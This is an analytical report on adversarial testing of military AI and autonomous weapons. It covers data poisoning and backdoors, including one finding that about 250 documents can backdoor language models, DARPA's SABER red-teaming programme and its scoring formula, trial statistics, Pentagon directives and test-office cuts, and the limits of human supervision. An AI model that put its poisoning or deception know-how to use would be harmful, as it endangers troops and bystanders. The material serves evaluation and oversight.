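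These results are promising, but the test was fairly easy. Half the pictures were poisoned, the patterns were inserted digitally, and none of the three patterns was designed to get past AutoDetect. AutoDetect did little better than guessing when the patterns were very small. It also needs some pictures known to be clean, although 99 were enough for the military set.

A low rate of poisoning would make the poisoned pictures much harder to pick out. Suppose 100 pictures in a data set of 100,000 are poisoned, and a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of each kind. It will flag 95 poisoned pictures and 4,995 clean ones. The developers could discard everything it flags and lose only about 5 percent of their data. Five poisoned pictures would remain, and whether that matters depends on how many an attacker needs.

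An attacker can plant a backdoor in some models by poisoning very few training examples. Liezenga and colleagues point to stealthier attacks on models that give one label to a whole picture. One of these, *Narcissus* (2023), needed to alter at most 0.05 percent of the training pictures and left their labels correct, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. For the largest, with 13 billion adjustable settings, this was about 0.00016 percent of the training text. The number of documents needed stayed roughly constant as the models and their training data grew, so the additional clean data did not weaken the attack.

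It is unclear how far this applies to weapons. The backdoor in the language models only made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which may be easier to plant than a precise mistake about one kind of vehicle. Finding and labelling objects is also a different task from generating text. In TNO's experiment, even 20 percent of the collection would have been only about 290 pictures, so its high percentages do not show that an attacker would need many. A test on a much larger military data set could show whether the share or the number of poisoned pictures matters more.

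Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal a well-made backdoor, because the test pictures probably won't contain the trigger. Developers can instead reduce the opportunities for tampering. The HACMS team generated each aircraft's final software directly from the checked design, which left little opportunity to insert a change in between. A comparable process for a recognition model would record where every picture came from, who labelled it and which earlier model the training started from. Developers who start from a public model usually cannot reconstruct that history, so they would have to trust its original makers or train a new model from data they control.

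## What testing could show

Testing can show that a weapon rarely fails in the conditions its testers sample, and it can uncover weaknesses that an opponent might exploit, but it cannot show that none remain. The best available evidence that a weapon would withstand an opponent's attacks is that a capable team, with good knowledge of the weapon and plenty of time, tried to make it fail and could not. DARPA's SABER programme is meant to produce such evidence for military AI, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

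### What ordinary trials establish

Suppose a weapon completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean run would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. A simple approximation covers other numbers of trials:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3 / number of trials, if none failed

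Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the testers need about 475 trials instead of 300 to support the 1 percent limit.

The trials have to be independent and resemble real use. Three hundred passes over the same vehicle on one sunny afternoon provide little more evidence than one pass, and the same is true of near-identical video frames.

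A system can also score well on single attempts and still be inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on easy questions. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged about 86 percent when success required answering each of four related questions correctly four times.

### Why ordinary trials are not enough against an opponent

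Suppose the weapon always fails in one condition in a thousand, such as an unusual combination of light, angle and background. The chance that 300 random trials all miss that condition is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 percent. In that case, the testers would report no failures and correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1 percent, since the true rate is 0.1 percent. But an opponent who can find and recreate the condition can make the weapon fail every time.

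More random trials help find only the more common weaknesses. About 3,000 trials would give a 95 percent chance of encountering, at least once, a weakness present in one condition in a thousand, but a weakness present in one condition in a million would take about 3 million. Just ten features of a scene, with five possible settings each, make almost 9.8 million combinations.

Testers are much more likely to find failures if they search for them as an opponent would. If an informed search hits the weakness once in 20 attempts instead of once in 1,000, then 60 attempts will miss it only about 5 percent of the time. However, such a search does not measure how often the weapon would fail in normal use, because the attempts were chosen to cause failures. Three failures in 60 of these attempts do not imply a 5 percent failure rate in service. Testers therefore need both random trials and deliberate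 searches, and should report the results separately.

Demonstrating a weakness takes far fewer trials than ruling one out. A weapon might succeed in all ten ordinary runs but in only five of ten runs under a suspected attack. If the attack had no effect, all five failures would fall in the attacked runs by chance only 1.6 percent of the time. These 20 runs can therefore provide good evidence of a weakness, although even thousands of runs without a failure may miss one.

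A report that an attacking team found nothing means very little unless it states how long the team searched. Suppose a weakness takes a skilled team ten weeks to find on average, with the same chance of success each week. A team that works for one week will miss it about 90 percent of the time, while an enemy with a year will find it more than 99 percent of the time. Real searches are less regular, since teams learn as they go and also run out of ideas, but the length of the search still matters.

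### DARPA's SABER programme

The Pentagon has well-established procedures for mounting cyber attacks on its own systems during operational testing, in which the intended users operate a system in realistic conditions. It has no equivalent for attacks on a system's AI, according to DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). Most earlier experiments took place in laboratory conditions, so DARPA treats their success rates as an upper bound. That bound covers only methods researchers have already tried, and an enemy with a new method could exceed it.

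In slides with the same title, Bastian (2025), the army officer who manages SABER, said the Pentagon lacked adequate tools, procedures for using them, a testing ground, and guidelines for certifying the teams. He told SIGNAL Media that work on these risks had been "overly focused on the model" instead of the whole system (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*).

SABER consists of two exercises over 24 months. Both use existing systems that DARPA says armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

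| | Ground vehicle | Small drone |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself over rough ground to a destination | Carry out missions such as reconnaissance or strikes |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, satellite navigation, lidar and radar | Cameras, possibly with thermal imaging |
| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Planned timing | Months 5 to 13 | Months 14 to 22 |

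Each exercise has four experiments of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, a government team uses only existing tools to set a baseline. The other three add tools that contractors have developed for the programme.

The call for proposals states that the attackers will start without passwords, planted backdoors or a copy of the model and must gain access themselves. In later answers to bidders, however, DARPA promised to test four levels of access, including full knowledge. The experiments will also include poisoned training data and compare obvious attacks with stealthy ones. A person will supervise the machines, and the attackers will get credit for degrading that person's decisions as well as the machines' performance.

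If it goes to plan, SABER will be much more realistic than the published experiments on patches, most of which tested a detector alone. It still leaves out some important cases. The programme covers only attacks that work through the AI, so the attackers are not allowed to take over the steering directly. A machine could do well in SABER and still be easy to hack by means that bypass the AI. The programme also excludes generative models, and DARPA told bidders to assume that the machines would not operate as a swarm.

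Average speed measures delay fairly well but danger poorly. A vehicle that stops because its sensors disagree may be doing what its designers intended, yet it would score as badly degraded. A vehicle that drove at full speed into a place it should have avoided might lose no speed. The drone measure has a similar problem, because it counts a drone that breaks off its attack and a drone that strikes the wrong object as the same kind of mission failure. DARPA calls these the main measures, so the teams may record others that distinguish such cases.

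DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in November 2025, but the publicly known contracts came later. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems in February 2026. Lockheed Martin received a contract worth up to $4.7 million the same month, according to HigherGov's contract data page *HR001126CE029*. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

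If the 24 months began in February 2026, the ground exercise would run from about June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise would finish around November 2027. DARPA may therefore already have baseline results for the ground vehicle. Much of the work is classified and DARPA has to approve any publication, so the lack of published results is not evidence that the machines perform well or badly.

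### Working through SABER's formula

DARPA gives its attackers a score for effectiveness, *R*:

*R* = 1 / (*θ*₁*P* + *θ*₂*T* + *θ*₃*C*)

*P* is the machine's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so it is 1 if the attack does nothing and 0 if the machine stops working. *T* and *C* are the time and money the attackers spend preparing and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights *θ* add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters. DARPA wants *R* to be 10, 20 and 40 percent above the baseline in the second, third and fourth experiments.

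The following figures are invented. The vehicle averages 20 kilometres an hour without an attack, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost.

| Attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | Weighted sum (1/*R*) | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline attack, slows the vehicle to 12 km/h | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 2.22 |
| More damaging attack, slows it to 8 km/h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 2.86 |
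| Quicker and cheaper attack, slows it to 12 km/h | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.86 |
| Slow and expensive attack, slows it to 10 km/h | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 1.54 |
| No attack at all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

The more damaging attack and the cheaper one both raise *R* by 29 percent. DARPA intends this kind of trade-off, since an enemy might prefer either. But under the formula, an expensive attack that halves the vehicle's speed also scores worse than no attack. A heavier weight on performance makes such results less likely, though they could still occur when an attack has a small effect and a high cost.

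As defined in the call for proposals, the reciprocal, 1/*R*, falls when the risk to the vehicle rises, so it can't be the "proxy measure for operational security risk" that Bastian's slides describe. In the example, it falls from 0.45 to 0.35 when the attack becomes more damaging or cheaper. Ranking machines by this number as a measure of risk would make the easiest one to attack look the safest. It could serve as a rough measure of *resistance*, for which higher is better.

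One entry in the slides makes 1/*R* rise with the damage an attack does, but 1/*R* still fails as a measure of risk. For the drone, *P* is the mission failure rate divided by the success rate. Suppose the drone normally completes 90 percent of its missions. An attack that makes 40 percent fail gives a *P* of 0.44, and one that makes 70 percent fail gives 0.78. With this formula, *R*, the attackers' score, falls as their attacks get better, and 1/*R* still gives a slow, expensive attack a higher risk than a quick, cheap one. The entry is probably a slip, and the definition in the call for proposals is the one to use.

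*R* does rise as attacks improve, but it isn't a measure of risk either. It depends on the attackers' skill, so an unskilled team would make a vulnerable machine look secure. DARPA may change the weights between exercises, and it will choose the scales for time and cost only after seeing each baseline, so the vehicle's score will not be comparable with the drone's. The formula also ignores how likely an enemy is to try an attack and how much harm a failure would do. A commander would learn more from separate estimates of those two things and of the attack's chance of success than from a single score.

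### What a convincing test regime would contain

A good test would support a specific claim, such as "Six testers who had the source code spent twelve weeks trying to make version 4 of the weapon attack something outside its permitted targets, and failed in all 80 field runs." A commander can judge whether the likely enemy has more time or skill than those testers.

Such a claim has to begin with a declared threat model. An enemy is not bound by that model, and builders may defend only against the attacks it lists. Testers can reduce this problem by reserving part of their time for attacks outside it. Testing at several levels of access, as DARPA plans to do, also shows an army how much it depends on keeping the software secret.

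At least some of the testers should know how the defence works, as the red team that attacked DARPA's verified helicopter did. A real enemy may know less, so the result shouldn't be treated as a forecast, but the test is still worth running. The testers can report results with inside knowledge as a worst case and results without it as a more ordinary one.

The regime also needs **whole-system trials** with the real sensors, the software that acts on their output and the people who supervise the weapon. Other parts of the system may correct a detector's mistake or make it worse. These trials are slow and expensive, and a failed run may not show which part went wrong. The sensible compromise is to search widely in simulation, confirm the most serious findings in the field, and record the output of every stage. Simulation alone is not enough to clear a weapon, because it may leave out conditions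 that matter.

Testers should **record effort as well as outcomes**, and include failed attempts. SABER does this for time, money and computing. Such figures go out of date quickly, particularly if AI agents learn to design attacks by themselves. An attack may also take a lot of effort to develop but little to repeat, as with the Go attack that people learned to use without a computer. SABER's formula combines the effort of preparing an attack with the effort of delivering it. Separate figures would be more useful, because an enemy can prepare an attack once and use it many times.

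**Retesting after each update** is the hardest element to reconcile with military practice, because results for one version may not hold for the next. A SABER exercise takes nine months, while the Department of War wants to be able to deploy new commercial models within 30 days. If a weapon's builders updated it monthly, a full exercise would be out of date long before it ended. Delaying an update for testing can also be dangerous if the update fixes a weakness that the enemy is already using.

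Testers could match the retest to the size of the change, rerunning every known attack automatically after a small update and starting a new search after a large one. This would be much better than not retesting, but KataGo's repairs stopped the known attacks and then failed against new ones. A quick rerun can show that an old problem has returned, but it is weak evidence that no new one has appeared. DARPA's announcement of SABER promised "more than just one-off verifications", though the programme has no budget or schedule beyond its two years.

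**Independence** matters because a weapon's builder wants it to pass. In SABER, the government team designs the exercises, carries out the attacks and evaluates them, and DARPA applies the effectiveness score to both that team and the contractors. The team therefore has little reason to hide a machine's weaknesses, but it has a reason to show that its attacks have improved. That may be acceptable in a research programme, but a test that decides whether a weapon enters service should have a separate evaluator.

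The argument against using outside testers is that they know the weapon less well than its engineers do and may waste weeks learning what the engineers could explain in an afternoon. Outside testers can ask the engineers for help without letting them choose the trials or write the conclusions.

Finally, testers need to **define failure before the test**. In the experiments with drones that follow a person, the success rate depended heavily on how close the drone had to come for a trial to count as a success. Anyone who chose that distance afterwards could have supported almost any conclusion. Looking at many measures creates a similar problem. If each of 20 unrelated measures has a 5 percent chance of showing a false effect, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will.

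Criteria set before a test can miss unexpected failures, and builders may design a weapon to meet those criteria and little else. Testers should therefore report such failures too, and say which criteria they added after seeing the results. They should count missed targets separately from strikes on the wrong target.

### Secrecy and cost

A serious objection to publishing any of this is that a detailed account of a successful attack would help an enemy repeat it, and even a list of the attacks tested would reveal which ones the testers had not tried. An army could publish its method, the number of trials and the general level of access, and show the rest to cleared reviewers outside the programme. The public and most researchers would then have to trust the reviewers.

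Secrecy also restricts who can do the testing. Participants in SABER's field experiments need a Secret clearance, which rules out many of the academics who have broken published defences. DARPA lets some people without clearances contribute to unclassified research between experiments, but they cannot see whether their ideas worked on the real machine. An army that wants the best attackers to test its weapon may have to build an unclassified stand-in, and the results will carry over imperfectly.

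The three known SABER contracts, which cover work on two machines, are worth up to $12.6 million in total, excluding the government team and any other contractors. Field trials for a single weapon could cost as much. If each run cost $50,000, an invented but reasonable figure, 300 runs without a failure would cost $15 million and still support only the 1 percent limit for ordinary use. That expense is hard to justify for a cheap drone that its builders expect to replace within a year.

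Armies could spread the cost of testing by using the same recognition software in several weapons, and could then test it more thoroughly. They would still have to test each weapon as a whole, because the sensors and the rules for acting on their output would differ. An enemy who found a weakness in the shared software might also be able to use it against all of the weapons.

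## What militaries require and what they do

The United States requires testers to check whether its autonomous weapons work against an opponent who adapts. Public evidence does not show how often such tests happen or how well the weapons do in them. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut most of the civilian posts in the office that oversees operational testing, and by January 2026 the office had regained only a few.

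### Testing under Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 contains the main American rules on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, along with the department's definitions of autonomy. It requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". If a weapon uses AI, its developers also have to make it resilient to "adversarial attacks and spoofing".

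Weapons have to go through developmental and operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers check during design whether a system meets its technical requirements. The directive also calls for repeated cyber testing and analysis of unexpected behaviour. Testers have to confirm that they can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data, which would help an army respond to an attack it had noticed.

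The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum time for a red team to search. It calls for testers to verify that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so a weapon could pass even if it was designed to resist only weak attacks. The words "realistic and practicable" are also open to interpretation. A programme manager could cite DARPA's statement that nobody has practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, and leave adversarial patches out of the tests.

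The directive ties the standard of testing to how serious an unintended engagement, or interference by an outsider, would be. A single pass mark for every weapon would make little sense, because a gun that shoots down missiles far out at sea can tolerate different errors from a drone that searches a town. But a varying standard makes compliance hard to judge without knowing which one the testers chose.

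The rules on retesting are narrower. After a weapon's first operational test, the services must test further changes to make sure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", using simulation and other automated tools whenever feasible. They must also look for new operating states (conditions or modes the system can be in). The operational test office decides how much extra testing each new state needs.

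An update could pass this check and still make the weapon easier to deceive. The stop command and area limits might work perfectly while the retrained image model is confused by a pattern that did not affect the old one. The directive partly covers this by requiring the service that owns a weapon to watch for changes that call for more testing, so that the weapon continues to "resist interference by unauthorized parties". That phrase describes hacking better than it describes an enemy crew painting its own tank to deceive the weapon.

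### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most autonomous weapons outside a few exempt categories need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. A prototype that troops use in operations counts as fielded, so it needs the second review too.

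At the first review, the officials verify that plans exist for testing the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. At the second, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that it can be reprogrammed quickly, and that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use.

A modified version of an approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the original approval. Including countermeasures is sensible, but the rule covers modified weapons, and an enemy can develop a new countermeasure to a weapon that has not changed. In that case, the directive relies on monitoring to show that more testing is needed.

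| Type of system | Senior review | Directive's testing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon outside the exemptions | Required twice | Apply |
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no intended autonomous mode | Exempt | Apply |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon defending a staffed base or crewed platform against urgent or massed attacks by objects | Exempt | Apply |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon defending a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel against objects | Exempt | Apply |
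| Autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects | Exempt | Apply |
| Unarmed platforms, mines, cyber capabilities, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers manually | Outside the directive | Outside the directive |

The exemptions for defensive weapons exist because a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons probably matters more for deception, because a munition that uses an image model to home in on a chosen vehicle needs no senior review, even though an opponent could try to deceive it during its final approach.

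The boundary of that exemption is also unclear. An operator may select a specific group of targets. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive and the drones search for them one by one, the software has to identify which tanks belonged to the formation, and an opponent can exploit the software's mistakes. It is uncertain whether the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous.

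If there is an urgent military need, any reviewing official can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a legislative provision on notifying Congress of these waivers.

The waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules, but those rules are Pentagon policy, and Hegseth's January 2026 strategy lets a board that meets monthly waive requirements that are not in statute. The board could presumably waive the rules on testing against adaptive opponents, but not the operational testing that the law requires.

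### The revision that has not appeared

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. As of early December, nothing public shows that the Pentagon has issued the revision. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished a version that it has not released. The memorandum also requires an annual review, and CSIS notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle.

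The memorandum gives conflicting indications of what a revision might contain. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI, whose weaknesses an opponent can study at leisure. But it also requires rigorous testing and AI that is reliable, robust and controllable.

The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. That standard is demanding, but it does not mention an opponent who chooses the circumstances. If the revised directive used this definition in place of the current wording on adaptive adversaries, testers could meet it by testing only in bad weather and on unfamiliar terrain. There is no evidence that the Pentagon has made this change.

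The White House also asked for standard methods of testing national-security AI within 120 days, or by 3 October. White House officials review the methods before any publication, and the Pentagon and intelligence agencies may classify them. A separate roadmap should include an AI test range, if Congress pays for it.

A week after the memorandum came out, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would balance rapid adoption with preventing manipulation meant to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). His concern was partly diplomatic. The United States depends on allies for bases and overflight rights and might lose some of them after an accident with an autonomous weapon, so an enemy would have a reason to cause such an accident.

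Most tests of adversarial patches measure whether an attacker can hide a vehicle. An enemy who wanted to cause a diplomatic crisis would instead try to make the weapon hit an ally or a bystander, and might need to succeed only once. Senator Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

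The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to field these weapons faster. Hegseth announced the plans on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 for the command's initial operational capability. The command's mission includes integrating the forces and industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems. That leaves about ten months from the memo's date to settle which testing rules the command will work under.

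### Test manuals and rules for AI-assisted software

The directive leaves most of the practical detail to other documents. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101, which covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines how much damage a weapon does and how well a system survives being hit.

A separate manual for these systems makes sense. Testers of an ordinary guided missile can often predict how it will behave between two conditions they have tried. Making the same prediction for a trained model is much riskier, because the model may work in both conditions and fail somewhere in between. Testers also need to know what data the model learned from, or they may test it on scenes very similar to those it was trained on.

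The Pentagon's research and engineering office followed in February 2025 with a guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems. Unlike the procedures in a manual, its advice is not binding on programmes. But developmental testing is the better time to find a weakness to deception, because engineers can still change the sensors or collect new training data.

To cope with limited testing, the operational test office (DOT&E) recommends in its *2025 Annual Report* combining data from several test events statistically and using simulation to extend what live tests can cover. Combining data can make a small number of expensive flights more informative, but it works less well for assessing resistance to attack if the weapon's software changes between events.

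In December 2025, GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with practices that work well in product development, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting user feedback throughout. The rules for software and for urgent needs included some of these practices, but the rules for major programmes and for the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for prototypes and rapid fielding, mostly omitted them. According to a letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the Pentagon had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations by 12 August.

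The newest rules concern how programmers work. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August, and it took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Rules of this kind could reduce coding errors that an intruder might use, but they would do little against adversarial patches. If AI helps programmers produce updates faster, testers will have more versions to retest.

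### The cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons. The military services run most of the tests, but the office approves test plans for the programmes it oversees, evaluates the results and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. The directive also makes the office responsible for setting standards for realistic operational tests of autonomous weapons.

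On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, with no more than one senior executive, and 15 military staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that it had 126 authorised civilian posts before then, 106 of them filled. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justifies the cuts by citing an internal review, which found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. The memo puts the savings at more than $300 million a year.

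GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the authorised civilian posts by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

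The first column adds up to 89, 37 short of 126. The missing posts may have belonged to two directorates that the office abolished. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), one of them handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which seems a likely place for expertise on autonomous weapons.

The office has recovered unevenly. Cyber assessment, which helps find ways to take over a weapon, is almost back to its former size, but land warfare has about a quarter of its former posts. Staff told GAO that they were overseeing more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They identified a particular gap in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and spoofing, the forms of interference with the strongest wartime record.

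The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Programmes left the list because they had finished testing, because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, or because the office decided they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the workload per post has grown. There were about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the staff cut, nearly six just after it, and about four with 45 posts. These ratios are a rough measure of workload, since the posts include administrative staff and some programmes need far more work than others.

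Fast-track programmes get the least independent oversight. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff worried that the services might use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of fast-track autonomous weapons even when the office does not oversee them, but in that case the service that wants the weapon may be the only one checking the test results.

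Other disruptions were temporary or easier to fix. Hegseth's order ended the office's contractor support, including from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that manages the Pentagon's test data. Staff lost access to the data for about two months. They also had less secure workspace for classified programmes, which could seriously hamper tests of weapons whose weaknesses are secret.

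GAO credited the reorganisation with streamlining some processes. It warned of a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls, but did not identify a weapon that had. Part of the evidence is the opinion of staff whose colleagues had just lost their jobs. However, those staff are best placed to know what they no longer have time to check, and the figures support their account.

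The Pentagon has not published the study that recommended 30 posts. According to Military Times, it also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing. The financial argument is weak, since $300 million is 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon later proposed to spend in 2027. The Pentagon's argument about speed deserves more attention. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

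That trade can work when the risk is wasted money or a redesign, because troops get a useful weapon sooner and the Pentagon pays for its mistakes later. It works badly for weaknesses that an enemy can exploit. If testers miss one while the Pentagon is buying the weapon, the weapon goes into combat with that weakness, and troops and bystanders bear the risk.

### The Senate committee's proposals for 2027

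The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would put some of these requirements into law. Its main rules, as the Arms Control Association described them in July, would require operational testing against adaptive adversaries and a repository of failures and near misses. The directive already uses almost the same words about adversaries, but neither a revised directive nor the Pentagon's waiver board could remove a requirement set by statute.

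The rules the committee approved in June are only proposals unless a final act includes them. For them to become law, the full Senate and the House have to agree on a text, and the president has to sign it. In recent years Congress has usually finished its annual defence bill in December, and negotiators often change or drop a committee's provisions before then.

The bill would give the job to an office that has lost most of its staff. Congress has also tried to address this through the 2026 defense act, which requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to do its duties. But the letter from Senator Warren's office cites GAO's audit as evidence that the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement.

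A repository of incidents could be especially useful for detecting deception. A crew that loses one drone may blame a fault, but an analyst with records of 50 losses might notice that they happened near the same kind of object. Records of near misses would help for the same reason. But people can report only the incidents they notice, and GAO's 2018 audit found that operators often overlooked testers' cyber attacks. A description such as "struck the wrong vehicle" fits an attack and an ordinary mistake equally well, so entries would also need the weapon's software version and its sensor recordings, which will often be destroyed with it.

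### British and NATO rules

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers the ministry's AI generally, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers weapons. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry and refers projects with greater ethical risk to more senior people.

The wider British rules have a clear advantage because they would cover the AI in an unarmed drone that finds targets for artillery. The American directive does not cover such a drone, although deceiving it could cause the same wrongful strike as deceiving an armed one. But a risk-based system depends on someone rating the risk correctly at the start. If a project team assumes that nobody will try to deceive its software, the project may get too little scrutiny. The American review does not depend on such a rating, because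 a weapon's autonomy and intended use determine whether it needs approval.

NATO's approach is more general. In 2021 its members adopted six principles for using AI responsibly, and a revised strategy in 2024 called for an alliance-wide approach to testing. The principle on reliability closely resembles the one in the American directive, under which AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within them throughout its life. This rule is sound for ordinary errors, but an opponent will try to push a weapon outside those uses, and testing only within them would not show what happens then.

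NATO also relies heavily on its members to test and certify their own systems. An army that fights beside an ally's autonomous weapon may therefore have to trust tests it did not run, and the ally may be reluctant to share the details.

### What secrecy hides

Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how strictly it applies the senior review. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The services may not have proposed any weapon outside the exemptions, or they may have designed or classified their weapons to stay within them. These explanations have very different implications for oversight, and the public record does not show which is right.

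Public information about weapons testing in general has also shrunk. By 31 July 2026, the operational test office had removed its annual reports from its public website. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities from the reports. The law requires an unclassified version of the annual report. In August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded that the Pentagon restore the reports to the website.

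The official's concern is plausible. One report may reveal little, but a program that reads 20 years of them could find recurring weaknesses. Hiding reports that had been public for years does little to prevent this, because an interested government probably already has copies. The watchdog group POGO found that the files were still on the same website on 17 August, with only the links removed, and republished them. Withholding future reports would keep more information from an enemy, but also from Congress's outside advisers and the public.

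Secrecy is easier to justify for the details of a successful attack than for counts of how many autonomous weapons have gone through senior review, how many were rejected, how many received waivers, and how many faced a red team that attacked their AI. An enemy would learn very little from these counts, but Congress and the public could at least see whether the Pentagon was using its own rules.

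## Can human supervision or limits on use cover the remaining weakness?

Human supervision and limits on use can cover part of the remaining weakness. A supervisor can stop a deceived weapon only with independent information, enough time and a working way to intervene, and an opponent can interfere with each of these. Limits on where a weapon may fight, for how long and against which targets are more dependable than supervision, as long as they do not rely on the weapon's own perception. The main military objection to these limits is that they make the weapon less useful.

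### What supervision requires

The case for supervision has four premises: some weakness will remain, a person can notice when the weapon errs, that person has time to act, and the means of stopping the weapon still work. The first premise has the most support, since defences seldom stop every attack and tests cannot rule out the ones nobody has tried. The other three combine like this:

share of deceived engagements stopped = P(someone notices) × P(there is time, if someone notices) × P(the stop works, if there is time)

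If each probability is 80 percent, the supervisor stops only 51 percent of deceived engagements. An opponent can also lower several of these probabilities at once, for instance by jamming the command link while deceiving the camera.

| Premise | Supervised ship defence | Drone that has lost its link | Operator who sees only the system's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can notice the error | Sometimes | No | Rarely |
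| The person has time | Often only seconds | Makes no difference | Often |
| The stop works | Yes | No | Yes |

A ship's defensive system may fire at incoming missiles unless the crew stop it. The crew are on board, so jamming cannot cut them off from the controls, and they may have other radars and radio calls to check the system's readings against. But they have little time. With invented but reasonable figures, a missile that appears 15 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres per second arrives in 50 seconds. If the system fires by default, an opponent who wants it to hit the wrong target only has to keep the crew uncertain for that long.

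A crew with more time can still get it wrong. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew made the decision within a few minutes and under great stress. The ship's system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but some crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

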